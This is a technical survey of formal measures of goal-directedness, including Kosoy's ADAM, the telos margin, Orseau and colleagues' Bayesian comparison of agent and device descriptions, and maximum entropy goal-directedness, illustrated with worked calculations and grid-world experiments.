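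On the open grid, the rule "move to the target's column, then to its row" took perhaps 100 bits, and following it takes little computation. If stating the target and the reward takes 50 bits, and the beliefs take none, this goal gives a g of about 50 for a policy whose table takes 20,000 bits. The robot never wastes a move, but its g is low because its goal is easy to reach. A beginner at chess also gets a low g from the goal of winning, because very simple policies win as often. A low g can mean an easy goal or a clumsy agent, so it is weak evidence that a system has no goal. "Goal-directed intelligence" is a fair name for g, which combines having a goal with being good at something difficult.

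### A search that is short to describe and long to run

A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random but anyone can recompute. Suppose the goal is to output a number whose hash begins with n zeros, and the policy outputs x, the smallest such number. Each number has a 2^−n chance of qualifying, so x will be around 2^n and have about n binary digits.

Suppose the hash function takes 2,000 bits to program and n is 10,000. A program that tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it succeeds needs only the hash function, the number 10,000 and a loop, so K(x) is not much more than 2,000. The goal also takes a little over 2,000 bits, since checking x needs the same hash function, so finding x is no harder than stating the goal when difficulty is measured by K.

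C gives a different result if computing time has a weight of 1 and space has a weight of 0. Storing x takes about 10,000 bits. Searching for x takes about 2^10,000 steps, so C adds 10,000 bits for time to the length of the search program. Combining the methods doesn't help. If the program contains the first 4,000 digits of x, the search still has 2^6,000 possibilities, and the total is again at least 10,000 bits. C of the policy is therefore about n bits, and g is about n − C(U), or 8,000 bits.

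A policy that prints x from memory gets the same g as one that searches for x. This is appropriate for a measure of behavior, but it means a high g doesn't show that the system itself searches. The search may have happened earlier, during training or in a programmer's head.

The result also depends on the hash function having no shortcut. If someone found a way to compute x in n² steps, the time would add only about 27 bits and g would fall almost to zero. Kosoy (2023) mentions a related link to cryptography in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her overview of a research program on the mathematics of agents. Cryptography research connects the difficulty of computing a time-limited form of Kolmogorov complexity with the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

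No computer could run a search of 2^10,000 steps. With n = 60 the search is practical, but x takes only 60 bits to store, while the goal still takes 2,000 bits to state. This goal therefore gives a negative value, and a constant utility function, which takes almost no bits to state and which almost any policy satisfies, raises g to about zero. The practical search scores well only if the observer's programming language already includes the hash function. The gap in C is real, but it is small for searches that somebody could carry out, and the bits needed to state the goal can easily exceed it.

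### Goals copied from the policy and goals hidden in beliefs

The behavior-copying reward gives a g near zero. The policy π matches its own performance, so g is at most C(π) − C(U), and these two complexities are almost equal for this reward.

Kosoy counts a policy as goal-directed only if it has a utility function much simpler than the policy itself, so the overhead has to be "substantially negative". She explained this to a commenter who had asked whether a small overhead was supposed to distinguish goal-directed policies from the rest. The behavior-copying construction wraps the policy in a small extra function, and the commenter inferred that any policy can be represented as maximizing reward with minimal overhead. Kosoy answered that, by her standard, a small overhead is very large.

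The commenter then argued that C(π) could never exceed C(U) by more than a small constant, because any compression of the reward carries over to the policy through the wrapper. Kosoy replied that this holds only for the contrived copying reward, which specifies the right action at every step, so a program can read it off at once. A reward for checkmate doesn't specify any move. Finding a good one takes a planner, and C includes the planner's running time. If C measured only program length, the planner could serve as the wrapper, the commenter would be right for every reward, and the argument would end at the inequality at the start of this section.

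An observer can also encode a policy in the beliefs they attribute to the agent. Suppose a robot in a corridor always walks away from its charger. It could be maximizing its charge if it believes that the floor will collapse under any robot that approaches the charger. With strange enough beliefs, any policy is optimal for a simple utility function, so the total description length has to include the beliefs.

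Kosoy intended the divergence D to do this. It becomes infinite if ζ gives zero probability to something that is possible under ζ0, so an agent can't be completely dogmatic. But as she defined it, D seems to penalize dogmatism and not complexity. Suppose an agent gives 7/8 of its belief to a world in which all reward stops as soon as the agent departs from a particular list of 10,000 random moves, and the remaining 1/8 to ζ0. Since ζ contains ζ0 with a weight of 1/8, the divergence is at most log2 8 = 3 bits, however long the list is. If later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, departing from the list loses more in the first world than a policy could gain in all the others. Any policy that does as well must then reproduce the list, which takes about 10,000 bits. A patternless policy could therefore get a very high g from a simple utility function. Kosoy's later version doesn't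 have this problem, because it counts the description of the beliefs directly.

### When the environment has no program

Kosoy soon corrected her view that the measure had to include computation. The definition also works with K in place of C, provided ζ0 is the Solomonoff prior. This prior is a mixture of all computable environments that gives a weight of about 2^−k to an environment whose shortest program has k bits. The agent that maximizes expected reward under this prior is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed as a model of an ideal agent.

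The original inequality no longer limits the saving, because it included K(E), the length of a program for the environment, and the mixture has no program. Each environment in the mixture has one, but computing the mixture itself would require knowing which programs eventually halt. A planner that needs the mixture as an input therefore can't run. The saving comes back because, under the definition, beliefs that are exactly ζ0 still add nothing to an agent's description length, even though no program can produce them.

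Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI is not even limit computable. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its guesses until they settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when they have settled. They also constructed a limit-computable version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward.

Every perfectly goal-directed policy in this unbounded sense is uncomputable. Computable policies have finite scores, but those scores can be arbitrarily high. To see why, take a utility function for which no computable policy is optimal, and consider all policies with programs of at most a million bits. There are finitely many, so AIXI beats the best of them by some margin. Later rewards count for less and less, so a finite table that copies AIXI's actions for long enough falls short of AIXI by less than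 that margin. This table is a computable policy, and no program of at most a million bits does as well.

A program can't compute the entries of this table, so somebody has to supply them. In the discussion under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy explained that a program can estimate performance under the Solomonoff prior if it contains some digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Those digits have no shorter description, so each one makes the policy longer. She also noted that the gap is limited again if utility depends only on a fixed number of steps, because some optimal policy then has a finite description.

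For the robots and chess players that people can build, then, the unbounded definition doesn't restore the saving that the first inequality removed. They could get high scores only from information that no short program can compute, but a chess program is impressive because of what it computes from short rules.

### Comparing a policy with random ones

Kosoy noticed that her measure was close to optimization power, an older idea from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A system's optimization power depends on the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the system's preferences, as the one it brings about. If the share is one in 1,024, the power is log2 1,024 = 10 bits. With the utility function and the prior held fixed, g is essentially this number, except that it uses policies instead of outcomes and gives each policy a weight of 2^−C. If the simplest policy that does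 as well as π has a C of 50 and the next few have 55 or more, the total weight of these policies is only slightly above 2^−50, and its negative logarithm is about 50.

*PreDCA*, an explanation from 2022 of an alignment protocol that Kosoy designed, uses this form to work out what an agent wants. The protocol is meant to let an AI identify its user's utility function and act on it. It gives each utility function U a probability proportional to 2^−K(U), divided by the chance that a randomly drawn policy does at least as well on U as the agent. Taking logarithms gives each U the score

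−log2 (chance that a random policy does as well) − K(U).

The first term is the optimization power, and the second is the price of stating the goal.

The result depends on how one draws the random policies. One reader of *PreDCA* asked what would happen if all sequences of actions were equally likely, and suspected that the best-scoring utility function would be "act exactly as my brain would". Suppose the grid robot makes 10,000 moves, each chosen from four options, and a 1,018-bit program generates them. A random sequence has a 4^−10,000 chance of matching them all, so a utility function that rewards copying the robot's behavior scores 20,000 bits for performance and loses only about 1,018 for complexity. No ordinary goal can score higher for performance, because no utility function is harder for random sequences to satisfy.

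The reader thought this would happen if the number of actions exceeded the number of bits that describe the brain. Another reader thought the condition was unnecessary, reasoning that each additional action named adds one symbol to the utility function but divides the chance of a match by N, the number of possible actions. But naming a random one of N actions takes log2 N bits, which cancels the gain, so the first reader's condition does matter. Copying wins when the behavior is much longer than its shortest description.

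The remedy is to give simple policies a higher chance of being drawn. If a policy's shortest program is 1,018 bits long, a random draw picks that policy with a chance of about 2^−1,018, so the goal of copying it scores 1,018 − 1,018 = 0. A simple goal scores well if every policy that serves it equally well is complex.

If a policy serves two goals equally well, the score favors the simpler one, which a third reader of *PreDCA* saw as a danger. An ordinary person's behavior may promote happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain about as well as it promotes the happiness people would endorse on reflection. The chemical version is probably simpler, so the protocol would assign it a higher probability, even though most people wouldn't want an AI to keep brains in vats in the right chemical state.

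Comparing a policy with random draws also limits how often a high score can arise by luck. If we draw the policy from the same distribution as the policies it is compared with, its chance of being in the best 2^−d of that distribution for a given utility function is at most 2^−d. To score t bits on U, it has to be in the best 2^−(K(U) + t). If no program for a utility function is the beginning of another, the Kraft inequality says that 2^−K(U), summed over all utility functions, is at most 1. The chance of scoring t bits on at least one utility function is therefore at most 2^−t, the same limit as for saving t bits over a table. Kosoy expected a similar result for her original definition, namely that no fixed computable process would produce very high values of g except with small probability.

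### ADAM

Kosoy's 2023 overview renamed the measure the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. The theory of AIXI describes what an ideal agent does once its utility function is chosen. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls for a way to recognize which systems are agents, and of what kind, without assuming a utility function first. An earlier measure by Shane Legg and Hutter scores each policy by roughly its expected utility under the Solomonoff prior, and AIXI gets the highest possible score. Because the utility function is chosen in advance, an observer can't use this score to find out what a given system is pursuing.

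Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write ADAM as

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on U. M is a universal machine, and expected utility is calculated under the Solomonoff prior for M. Different machines give short programs to different worlds, so choosing M amounts to choosing what the agent expects. The last term is the length of the shortest joint description of the goal and these expectations.

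This is the main change from the first definition, and it means a policy can no longer be hidden in the beliefs without lengthening the machine's description. A machine whose prior gives 7/8 of its weight to a world built around 10,000 random moves must contain those moves, so its description takes about 10,000 bits and the gain disappears.

A policy π does as well as itself, so its score g can't exceed K(π) by more than a constant. Kosoy therefore reads g as roughly the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency. She also considered variants that replace the simplest rival or the best utility function with random draws from simplicity-weighted distributions. She slightly preferred the version above and left open whether all the versions give similar scores. By her account, changing the machine used to define K shifts the score only by a constant.

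A policy shouldn't score high just because it is complex. Most random policies have no short description, but Kosoy expects most of them to be unagentic. Xu and Rivera state that random policies score near zero on the measure, whereas Kosoy only conjectured a formal version of this claim.

She also asked how high a small machine can score. A policy with n internal states needs a table of n rows for each possible observation, with about log2 n bits per entry to name the next state. Its complexity, and hence its score, is at most proportional to n log n. It isn't clear that small machines can come close to this limit. A reader proposed a tighter limit, using a rival policy that tries out all machines up to the given size and imitates the best. Kosoy replied that no program can work out which machine is best, because performance depends on the uncomputable prior.

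Another reader raised a more basic problem in a comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. A computable approximation of AIXI consists of a general algorithm of fixed length, a utility function U, and a number that sets its accuracy. Suppose that number is A(k, k), where A is the Ackermann function, which grows so quickly that A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Stating the number takes only about log2 k bits. The resulting agent needs more computation to plan than any physical machine could supply, yet its program is longer than U by little more than the length of the general algorithm. A very powerful optimizer could therefore have a low score.

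The reader didn't present this as a proof. A much simpler utility function might also give the same agent a high score, and ruling this out requires assuming that the same algorithm, aimed at the simpler function, would serve it at least as well as the original agent does. This is plausible in most cases, since an agent is seldom best at something it isn't trying to do. Kosoy called the point important, said she was well aware of it, and expected the unbounded version of ADAM to be only a toy model. A realistic version would use a measure such as C. The agent's running time would then raise its value on that measure by the logarithm of a number like A(k, k), and that logarithm is itself enormous.

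ADAM also cannot be calculated directly. Xu and Rivera attribute this to having to take a maximum over all utility functions and all universal machines. Their own measure replaces the complexity of a utility function with the number of steps to which a reward function assigns a reward. These steps are easy to count, but under this measure a reward with a simple pattern across a thousand states is more complex than ten unrelated numbers. A later review under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes active research in several directions but more open problems than people to work on them. One open problem for ADAM is whether an agent with a high enough score must have a well-defined goal.

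### The telos margin

*Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* reaches a similar measure, starting from the remark that humans carry out evolved adaptations rather than maximize utility. The post treats this as a question of which description is simpler. It defines an agent's telos (Greek for "purpose") as the complexity of its behavior, plus a constant, minus the complexity of the simplest utility description.

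The behavior complexity is K(π). The utility description has two parts. The first is a utility function on whole histories for which the agent's behavior is exactly optimal under Solomonoff's prior for the unknown environment. The second is what the post calls specification complexity, included so that a constant utility function doesn't count as a short description.

In the post, each policy's share among the optimal ones depends on its algorithmic probability, the chance that a random program produces it, which is about 2^−K(π). Let P(U) be the total algorithmic probability of all policies optimal for U. The agent's share is then 2^−K(π) / P(U), and the specification complexity is K(π) + log2 P(U). When we subtract this from the behavior complexity, K(π) cancels:

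telos = constant + max over U of [ −log2 P(U) − K(U) ].

Apart from the constant, this is the score from the random-draw comparison, with a simplicity-weighted draw and the added condition that the agent must be optimal. The only policies that do at least as well as an optimal policy are themselves optimal, so the telos margin and Kosoy's measure are nearly the same, except that Kosoy's also applies to agents that make mistakes.

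The post's main example is an AI that maximizes the number of paperclips. According to the post, the AI's behavior complexity is tremendous, as shown by its ability to respond to any obstacle, while a test for paperclips is tiny, so its telos would be "unthinkable". This doesn't follow for an AI that runs on a computer. Suppose the AI's code has ten million bits, of which ten thousand recognize paperclips. The code produces all of the AI's responses, so its behavior complexity is at most ten million bits, however varied those responses are. The excess over the goal's complexity is at most about the length of the remaining code. A programmer who wrote an equally good planner in less code would lower this limit without making the AI any less goal-directed.

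The condition of exact optimality also rules out "maximize paperclips" as the utility function of any computable AI. An agent that is optimal for paperclips under Solomonoff's prior would be a version of AIXI, which no computer can run, and a computable AI will sometimes choose a worse action than that agent would. A utility function for which the AI is exactly optimal has to account for each of these mistakes. If the mistakes follow no simple rule, the function becomes almost as long as the policy, and the telos falls toward zero. The claim of an enormous telos is right for the uncomputable agent, for which P(U) is zero and the telos is infinite.

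The post places humans in the middle, because their goals are so varied that the simplest utility function for them is not much better than a list of adaptations. It also suggests that intelligence and telos are mostly independent, so people could build intelligent systems that don't really want anything. But a low telos wouldn't provide much reassurance, because a computable paperclip maximizer could have one too.

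The post puts a pocket calculator at the bottom of the scale because its only goal would be to give the right answer, which is as complex to state as what the calculator does. This is convincing for a key that multiplies, but less so for a key that splits a number into factors. The factoring key's goal is "show two numbers greater than 1 whose product is the number on the display", and checking this takes one multiplication. If the number has 60 digits and two prime factors of about equal size, trying every possible divisor takes around 10^30 steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 100. Under C, the factoring key can therefore be more complex than its goal. Faster factoring methods narrow the gap, but as long as finding factors takes more work than checking them, Kosoy's bounded measure can rate the factoring key as more goal-directed than the multiplication key, even though most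 people would say that neither key wants anything.

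## Comparing agent and device descriptions by Bayes' rule

ADAM and the telos margin both require a maximum over every possible utility function, which no program can compute. Orseau and colleagues ask how probable it is that a system is an agent, given the inputs it received and the outputs it produced. An observer can answer this question with a limited set of candidates. They compare two kinds of hypothesis, devices and agents. A device is a rule that turns the history of inputs and outputs directly into probabilities for the next output. An agent is a nearly optimal policy for some utility function in some environment.

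### From two mixtures to one probability

The observer gives each device d a prior weight w_d, with all the weights adding up to 1. If the system is a device, the probability of the outputs y given the inputs x is the weighted average

M_d(y|x) = Σ w_d d(y|x).

The average for agents runs over utility functions u instead, and π_u is the nearly optimal policy for u:

M_g(y|x) = Σ w_u π_u(y|x).

Orseau and colleagues give "agent" and "device" a prior probability of 1/2 each. Bayes' rule then yields

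P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

An optimal code based on M_d describes the outputs in L_d = −log2 M_d bits, and one based on M_g describes them in L_g = −log2 M_g bits. The odds that the system is an agent are M_g / M_d = 2^(L_d − L_g), so the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between the two description lengths. If the agent description is one bit shorter, the odds are 2 to 1, and if it is ten bits shorter, the probability that the system is an agent exceeds 99.9 percent.

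These lengths already include the bits needed to state a hypothesis. M_g is at least w_u π_u(y|x) for any single utility function u, so L_g is at most −log2 w_u − log2 π_u(y|x). The first term is the number of bits needed to specify u, and the second is the number needed to specify y given x under π_u.

The probability measures how sure the observer can be about which description is shorter, not how strongly the system pursues a goal. If the agent description saves half a bit per step, the odds in its favor are about 1,000 to 1 after 20 steps and a million to 1 after 40, although the system behaves the same way throughout.

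### Coding an agent's mistakes

A perfectly optimal policy gives every mistake a probability of zero, so one slip would rule out the goal. Orseau and colleagues therefore use ε-greedy agents. With probability 1 − ε, such an agent takes one of the best actions, each equally likely. With probability ε, it takes one of the other actions, again each equally likely. The observer doesn't know ε, so the method averages over all values from 0 to 1. If T+ of the T actions are optimal, the code length for a given goal is the sum of

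- log2(T + 1) bits for the number of mistakes
- the logarithm of the number of ways to choose T+ steps out of T, for the places where they occur
- the logarithm of the number of best actions, for each optimal step
- the logarithm of the number of other actions, for each mistake.

Suppose a robot makes 30 moves, choosing each from four options, one of which is best. Listing the moves takes 60 bits. If the robot always makes the best move, about 5 bits remain to be specified once the goal is given. If it makes three mistakes, there are 4,060 ways to place them, which adds 12 bits, and specifying which wrong move it made each time adds almost 5 more. The total is 22 bits, still far below 60.

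### Solomonoff and speed priors

Orseau and colleagues first consider a Solomonoff prior over devices, which gives a device whose program has l bits a weight of 2^−l. If one of these programs predicts the system well, the weighted mixture of all of them predicts almost as well, with a code at most l bits longer. But Kosoy's problem with K also applies here, because some of the programs consist of a planner and a utility function. If an interpreter that runs any agent takes c bits, an agent description can never be more than about c bits shorter than the device description, however long the observer watches.

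An observer can even classify a goal-directed system as a device if its faults are regular. Suppose a robot heads for a target but makes a wrong move at every tenth step, always turning left of the best direction. The ε-greedy code uses 0.63 bits per step to encode these errors, for as long as the robot runs. A device program with a 1,000-bit planner, the same target and a 50-bit rule for the errors needs no additional bits per step. It becomes the shorter description after about 1,700 steps, so the observer would then classify the robot as a device, even though it has an obvious destination.

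The speed prior, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, penalizes programs for running time as well as length. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016), Filan, Hutter and Leike analyzed his version and introduced a variant in which a program of l bits that runs for t steps has a weight of 2^−l / t, equivalent to a penalty of l + log2 t bits. This variant penalizes a device that contains a planner for the time it spends planning, but doesn't penalize the agent hypothesis for planning time. As with Kosoy's C, the logarithm keeps the time penalty small, so a billion steps add only about 30 bits. Both speed priors are computable, unlike Solomonoff's, but Filan and colleagues proved that neither is computable in polynomial time.

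Counting no bits for planning creates the opposite risk. A utility function can copy a device's behavior, and if the penalty on devices is too high, the copy counts for fewer bits than the device itself and everything looks like an agent. To correct this, Orseau and colleagues suggest weighting each utility function u by, for example, 2^(−2l(u)) instead of 2^(−l(u)), where l(u) is its length. This doubles the number of bits counted for a goal.

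The alignment researcher Adam Shimi called the penalty ad hoc, since the argument doesn't determine its size and it also penalizes genuine goals. Shimi had found no concrete case in which the penalty fails. One can construct a candidate case, but whether the penalty fails there depends on which speed prior is used for the devices.

Schmidhuber's prior comes from a procedure that runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length l up to i runs for 2^(i−l) steps, so a program that needs t steps first finishes in about phase l + log2 t. The prior multiplies a weight of 2^−i for the phase by 2^−l for the program. Filan and colleagues showed that this equals 2^(−2l) / t, up to a constant factor. The prior therefore penalizes a device's length twice, so Filan and colleagues' variant, which penalizes it only once, has a weaker length penalty.

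Two systems are each simulated in 2^30 steps. The first follows a reactive rule of 500 bits, which a utility function of 550 bits can reproduce. The second is a delivery robot whose goal takes 2,000 bits because it includes a long list of addresses. Describing the robot as a device takes another 1,000 bits for the planner. The table lists the length in bits of the device description, then of the agent description.

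| Prior for devices | Weight for goals | Reactive rule | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filan and colleagues | 2^(−l(u)) | 530 / 550 | 3,030 / 2,000 |
| Filan and colleagues | 2^(−2l(u)) | 530 / 1,100 | 3,030 / 4,000 |
| Schmidhuber | 2^(−l(u)) | 1,030 / 550 | 6,030 / 2,000 |
| Schmidhuber | 2^(−2l(u)) | 1,030 / 1,100 | 6,030 / 4,000 |

With Filan and colleagues' variant, doubling the length penalty on goals makes the delivery robot look like a device. The same happens to any agent whose goal is longer than the planner's length plus the logarithm of the running time. With Schmidhuber's prior, leaving out the doubling makes the reactive rule look like an agent, which is the problem Orseau and colleagues feared. Including it gives the expected answer in both cases. So the factor of 2 is well justified if the length penalty on devices is also doubled, and otherwise Shimi's suspicion is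 right. Xu and Rivera write the weight as 2^(−λl(u)) with an adjustable constant λ, which makes the choice explicit but doesn't settle it.

### Seven results from a grid

The experiments use neither of these priors. The system is a triangle in a walled grid, and the experimenter chooses its moves. A device senses only the type of cell ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of four colored balloons) and remembers its last move. This gives 24 possible contexts and, with four possible moves in each, 4^24 (about 3 × 10^14) deterministic devices. The device mixture also includes rules that choose at random, and in effect it learns from experience which moves are usual in each context. Encoding the first move in a new context takes 2 bits, but encoding ten identical moves in that context takes 8.2 bits in total, compared with 20 in a plain list.

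The agents have four possible goals, one for each balloon, each with weight 1/4. Under each goal, the reward is 1 for reaching its balloon and 0 everywhere else. For each goal, a standard planning method uses the true map to find the best moves from every cell. Neither the planner nor the map adds to the length of the agent description.

Orseau and colleagues report code lengths in nats, which use the natural logarithm, so one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the last column, a positive number means the agent description is shorter.

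| Path of the triangle | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Saved by the agent description (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 | −28.1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 9.9 |
| Detour to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 16.6 |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | −36.7 |
| Changing goals, with switching prior | 64.49 | 30.30 | 49.3 |
| Changing goals, without it | 64.49 | 92.14 | −39.9 |
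| Random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | −3.6 |

On the detour, the triangle takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route takes 36. Listing the 66 moves takes 132 bits. The device description takes 120.5 bits and the agent description 103.9, so the odds are nearly 100,000 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. On the straight path to the magenta balloon, the odds are only about 940 to 1. The more efficient path gives weaker evidence because a simple habit, such as continuing in the same direction, already predicts much of it. An observer therefore gets stronger evidence of a goal when the goal is hard to reach.

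Following walls looks more purposeful than circling, and Orseau and colleagues remark that one might say the triangle "wants to avoid walls". The rule "turn right when there is a wall in front" explains the movement without that goal. However, avoiding walls was not one of the four goals considered, so the 37-bit advantage of the device description shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon.

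Both descriptions of the random path are longer than a plain list. The method still gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because the probabilities of the two mixtures must add up to 1.

On the path with changing goals, the triangle heads toward one balloon but turns to the green one before arriving, so no single goal fits the path well. Orseau and colleagues, citing earlier findings that people often change goals on the way, add a switching prior, which averages over all sequences of goals and gives a switch at step t a probability of 1/(t + 1). A switch at step 20 therefore adds about 4.4 bits to the description, plus 2 bits to name the new goal. Assigning a new goal to every move doesn't make the description shorter than a list of the moves, because each switch adds more than the 2 bits needed to list a move.

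Switching shortens the agent description by 89 bits, so the comparison now favors the agent. Letting the devices change their rules halfway might have recovered some of the difference, but the comparison doesn't include that option. Since the triangle moves the same way in both rows, the reversal comes entirely from the choice of agent hypotheses.

The experimenters chose the paths in these demonstrations, and the method gives the answers most people would expect. The experiments don't test whether it would classify unfamiliar systems correctly. Orseau and colleagues suggest comparing its results with human judgments.

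### Hand-picked and trivial goals

Shimi's next objection is that the experiments work because somebody picked the four goals by hand, and the method offers no way to search for others. This is easy to fix when the goals are places. In a grid with 200 open cells, an observer could include every cell as a possible target. Naming one would take 7.6 bits instead of 2, so the agent description would grow by at most 5.6 bits. It would keep an advantage of at least 4 bits on the straight path and at least 11 on the detour. The objection is stronger for goals that depend on the whole history, such as "keep going round in circles", because there are far too many to list. If they were included, the method would have to rely largely on the penalty on long utility functions to limit the candidate goals, as the short list of balloons does in the experiments.

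Every policy is optimal for a reward that is the same everywhere, but such a reward predicts no behavior better than chance. In the ε-greedy rule, the best actions share the probability 1 − ε equally, so if all four moves are best, each gets at most 1/4. Shimi also argued that the full set of goals contains trivial ones like this, but confused allowing a behavior with predicting it, and so concluded that a constant reward would predict any behavior as well as possible and always come out as the best goal.

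The prediction is slightly worse than chance because, when every action is optimal, no other actions remain to receive the probability ε, and that share is lost. After averaging over ε, a constant utility gives a sequence of T moves the probability 4^−T / (T + 1). For 25 moves, this is a code of 54.7 bits, compared with 50 for the plain list. If the constant utility were a fifth goal alongside the balloons, naming it would add 2.3 bits, for a total of 57. The device description of the circling triangle takes 26 bits, so the comparison would still favor it.

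Shimi suggested that the problem would shrink if the prior were over optimal policies instead of rewards, because a goal for which every policy is optimal would then not make any policy more probable than another. Dividing the probability among the best actions already has this effect. For patternless behavior, a constant utility may well be the best available goal, but it has no advantage over a device that moves at random.

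Shimi's other example was a reward that is constant except in one state. The balloon goals have this form, and they are far from trivial. If the exceptional state is better than the rest, the planner takes the shortest route to it because later rewards count for less, and this usually leaves only one or two best moves. If the exceptional state is worse than the rest, nearly every move that avoids it is optimal, and the goal again predicts little.

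*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a related worry about a later measure. If a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that contains none, every strategy is equally good, so nobody can distinguish looking for cheese from wandering at random. Under the method of Orseau and colleagues, however, the goal "get the cheese" would shorten the description of the mouse's behavior no more than a constant utility does, so the observer would have no reason to attribute that goal to the mouse.

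### Can behavior separate agents from devices?

Simon McGregor, one of the method's three creators, later helped prove a theorem that seems to undermine it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) describe a system by an imagined environment and a condition for success, and treat the system as trying to succeed at least once. They show that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some such combination. It is enough to imagine an environment in which any departure from the system's actual behavior removes all chance of success. They call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge for anyone who hopes to recognize agents by their behavior. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

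The theorem shows that a fitting goal and environment exist, but not how long their descriptions are. The imagined environment has to contain the system's moves, just as the beliefs in Kosoy's first definition could hide a policy. Under a prior that favors short descriptions, this "goal" therefore gives the agent description of patternless behavior no advantage. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another, and they doubt that the contrived belief would be a useful explanation. The theorem is a strong argument against using optimality to identify agents, but the Bayesian comparison doesn't use it that way.

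*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) defines agents without comparing agent and device descriptions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the situation. The system and the problem together count as an agent if an observer can interpret the system's internal states as beliefs about the hidden part that change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive, and if the system's actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal. This is a stricter test of consistency, but a system could pass it even if a mechanical description were much shorter.

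Xu and Rivera keep the ratio but change the two probabilities in it. In one version, one is the probability of getting a policy by drawing a random reward function and then a near-optimal policy for it, and the other is the probability of drawing the same policy uniformly from all policies. The uniform draw is their rough substitute for the device mixture, and they describe the original as more elegant. The original also guards better against mistaking a simple habit for a goal. A uniform draw gives a simple habit no more weight than a patternless policy, so some of the regularity that a device mixture would explain by a short rule can count as evidence for a goal.

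### The average chess player

Shimi's most important criticism is that the method equates having a goal with being nearly optimal. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is plainly trying to win, despite having no chance and making many poor moves. The ε-greedy model allows for errors but spreads them evenly over all the moves that aren't best, whereas real players' mistakes are mostly moves that look good.

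This simplification can lengthen the description considerably. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, finds the best one 40 percent of the time, and otherwise picks evenly among four plausible alternatives. Listing a move without reference to the goal takes 4.9 bits. The ε-greedy code takes 3.9 bits, and a code that limits the other choices to the four plausible moves takes 2.2. Under the ε-greedy model, then, the goal of winning saves one bit per move, only about a third of what it could save, and a device description could easily save more.

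If the utility function counts only wins and the planner assumes a perfect opponent, an observer can't use the model to predict a player's moves in a lost position. Every legal move leads to defeat, so the model rates them all equally. The player still defends pieces and sets traps, hoping that the opponent will make a mistake. To predict these moves, the observer has to assume the player believes the opponent might err. Orseau and colleagues' general definition allows for agents that are uncertain about their environment, but in their experiments every agent knows the true map.

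Later experiments on a language model confirm that errors can have a pattern. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in small grids. In one version, which included a useless key, the model reached the goal in 98.9 percent of its attempts, but 75 percent of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. Some random errors would have gone that way too, so the figure overstates the key's influence. In a separate test, however, where a useless key lay on one of two equally short paths, the model picked it up 67 percent of the time. The model also made errors more often in larger grids and in grids with more walls, whereas an ε-greedy agent has the same error rate everywhere.

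Such patterns matter little to the choice between agent and device when errors are rare. In the grid with the useless key, 97.2 percent of the moves were optimal. If one move is best at each step, the ε-greedy code uses about 0.23 bits per move instead of 2. But the attraction to the key counts as noise in this model, so an observer who relied on the model would miss what may be a second, weaker goal.

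With a better model of planning, an observer can infer goals from much worse performance. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent as a planner that searches only a limited way ahead and replans as it goes. Their algorithm inferred goals accurately even when the agent failed or had to backtrack, and it outperformed methods based on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the family that includes Orseau and colleagues' agent mixture. The algorithm assumes that the agent has a goal and infers which one. An observer could still use such planners in the agent mixture and leave the device mixture unchanged, but would then have to describe a more complicated planner.

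MacDermott and colleagues, who consider the work of Orseau and colleagues the closest to their own, make a simpler change. They replace the ε-greedy agent with one that is as random as possible for the level of utility it achieves, so mistakes that lose more utility are less likely.

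## Measuring how well a goal predicts actions

The probability that a system is an agent doesn't show how strongly it pursues a goal. MacDermott and colleagues instead measure how much a goal helps to predict the system's actions. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares the goal's predictions with uniform guessing, so it doesn't need a mixture of mechanical descriptions for comparison.

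### The most random policy for each level of success

In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid. A piece of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse smells which side the cheese is on before moving. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A mouse that gets the cheese 80 percent of the time has an average utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

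Many policies reach this average. One mouse might move toward the cheese with probability 0.8 whichever side it is on. Another might always get the cheese on the left but only 60 percent of the time on the right. The first mouse's moves are more random, with an entropy of 0.72 bits compared with an average of 0.49 bits for the second. The second mouse does better on the left, which the goal doesn't explain. MEG therefore uses the most random policy at each level of success as the goal's prediction. This gives a family of predictions, from always missing the cheese to always getting it.

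The score of a policy π is the advantage that the best member of this family has over a uniform guess:

MEG_U(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ_t ( log m(a_t | s_t) − log (1/n) ) ].

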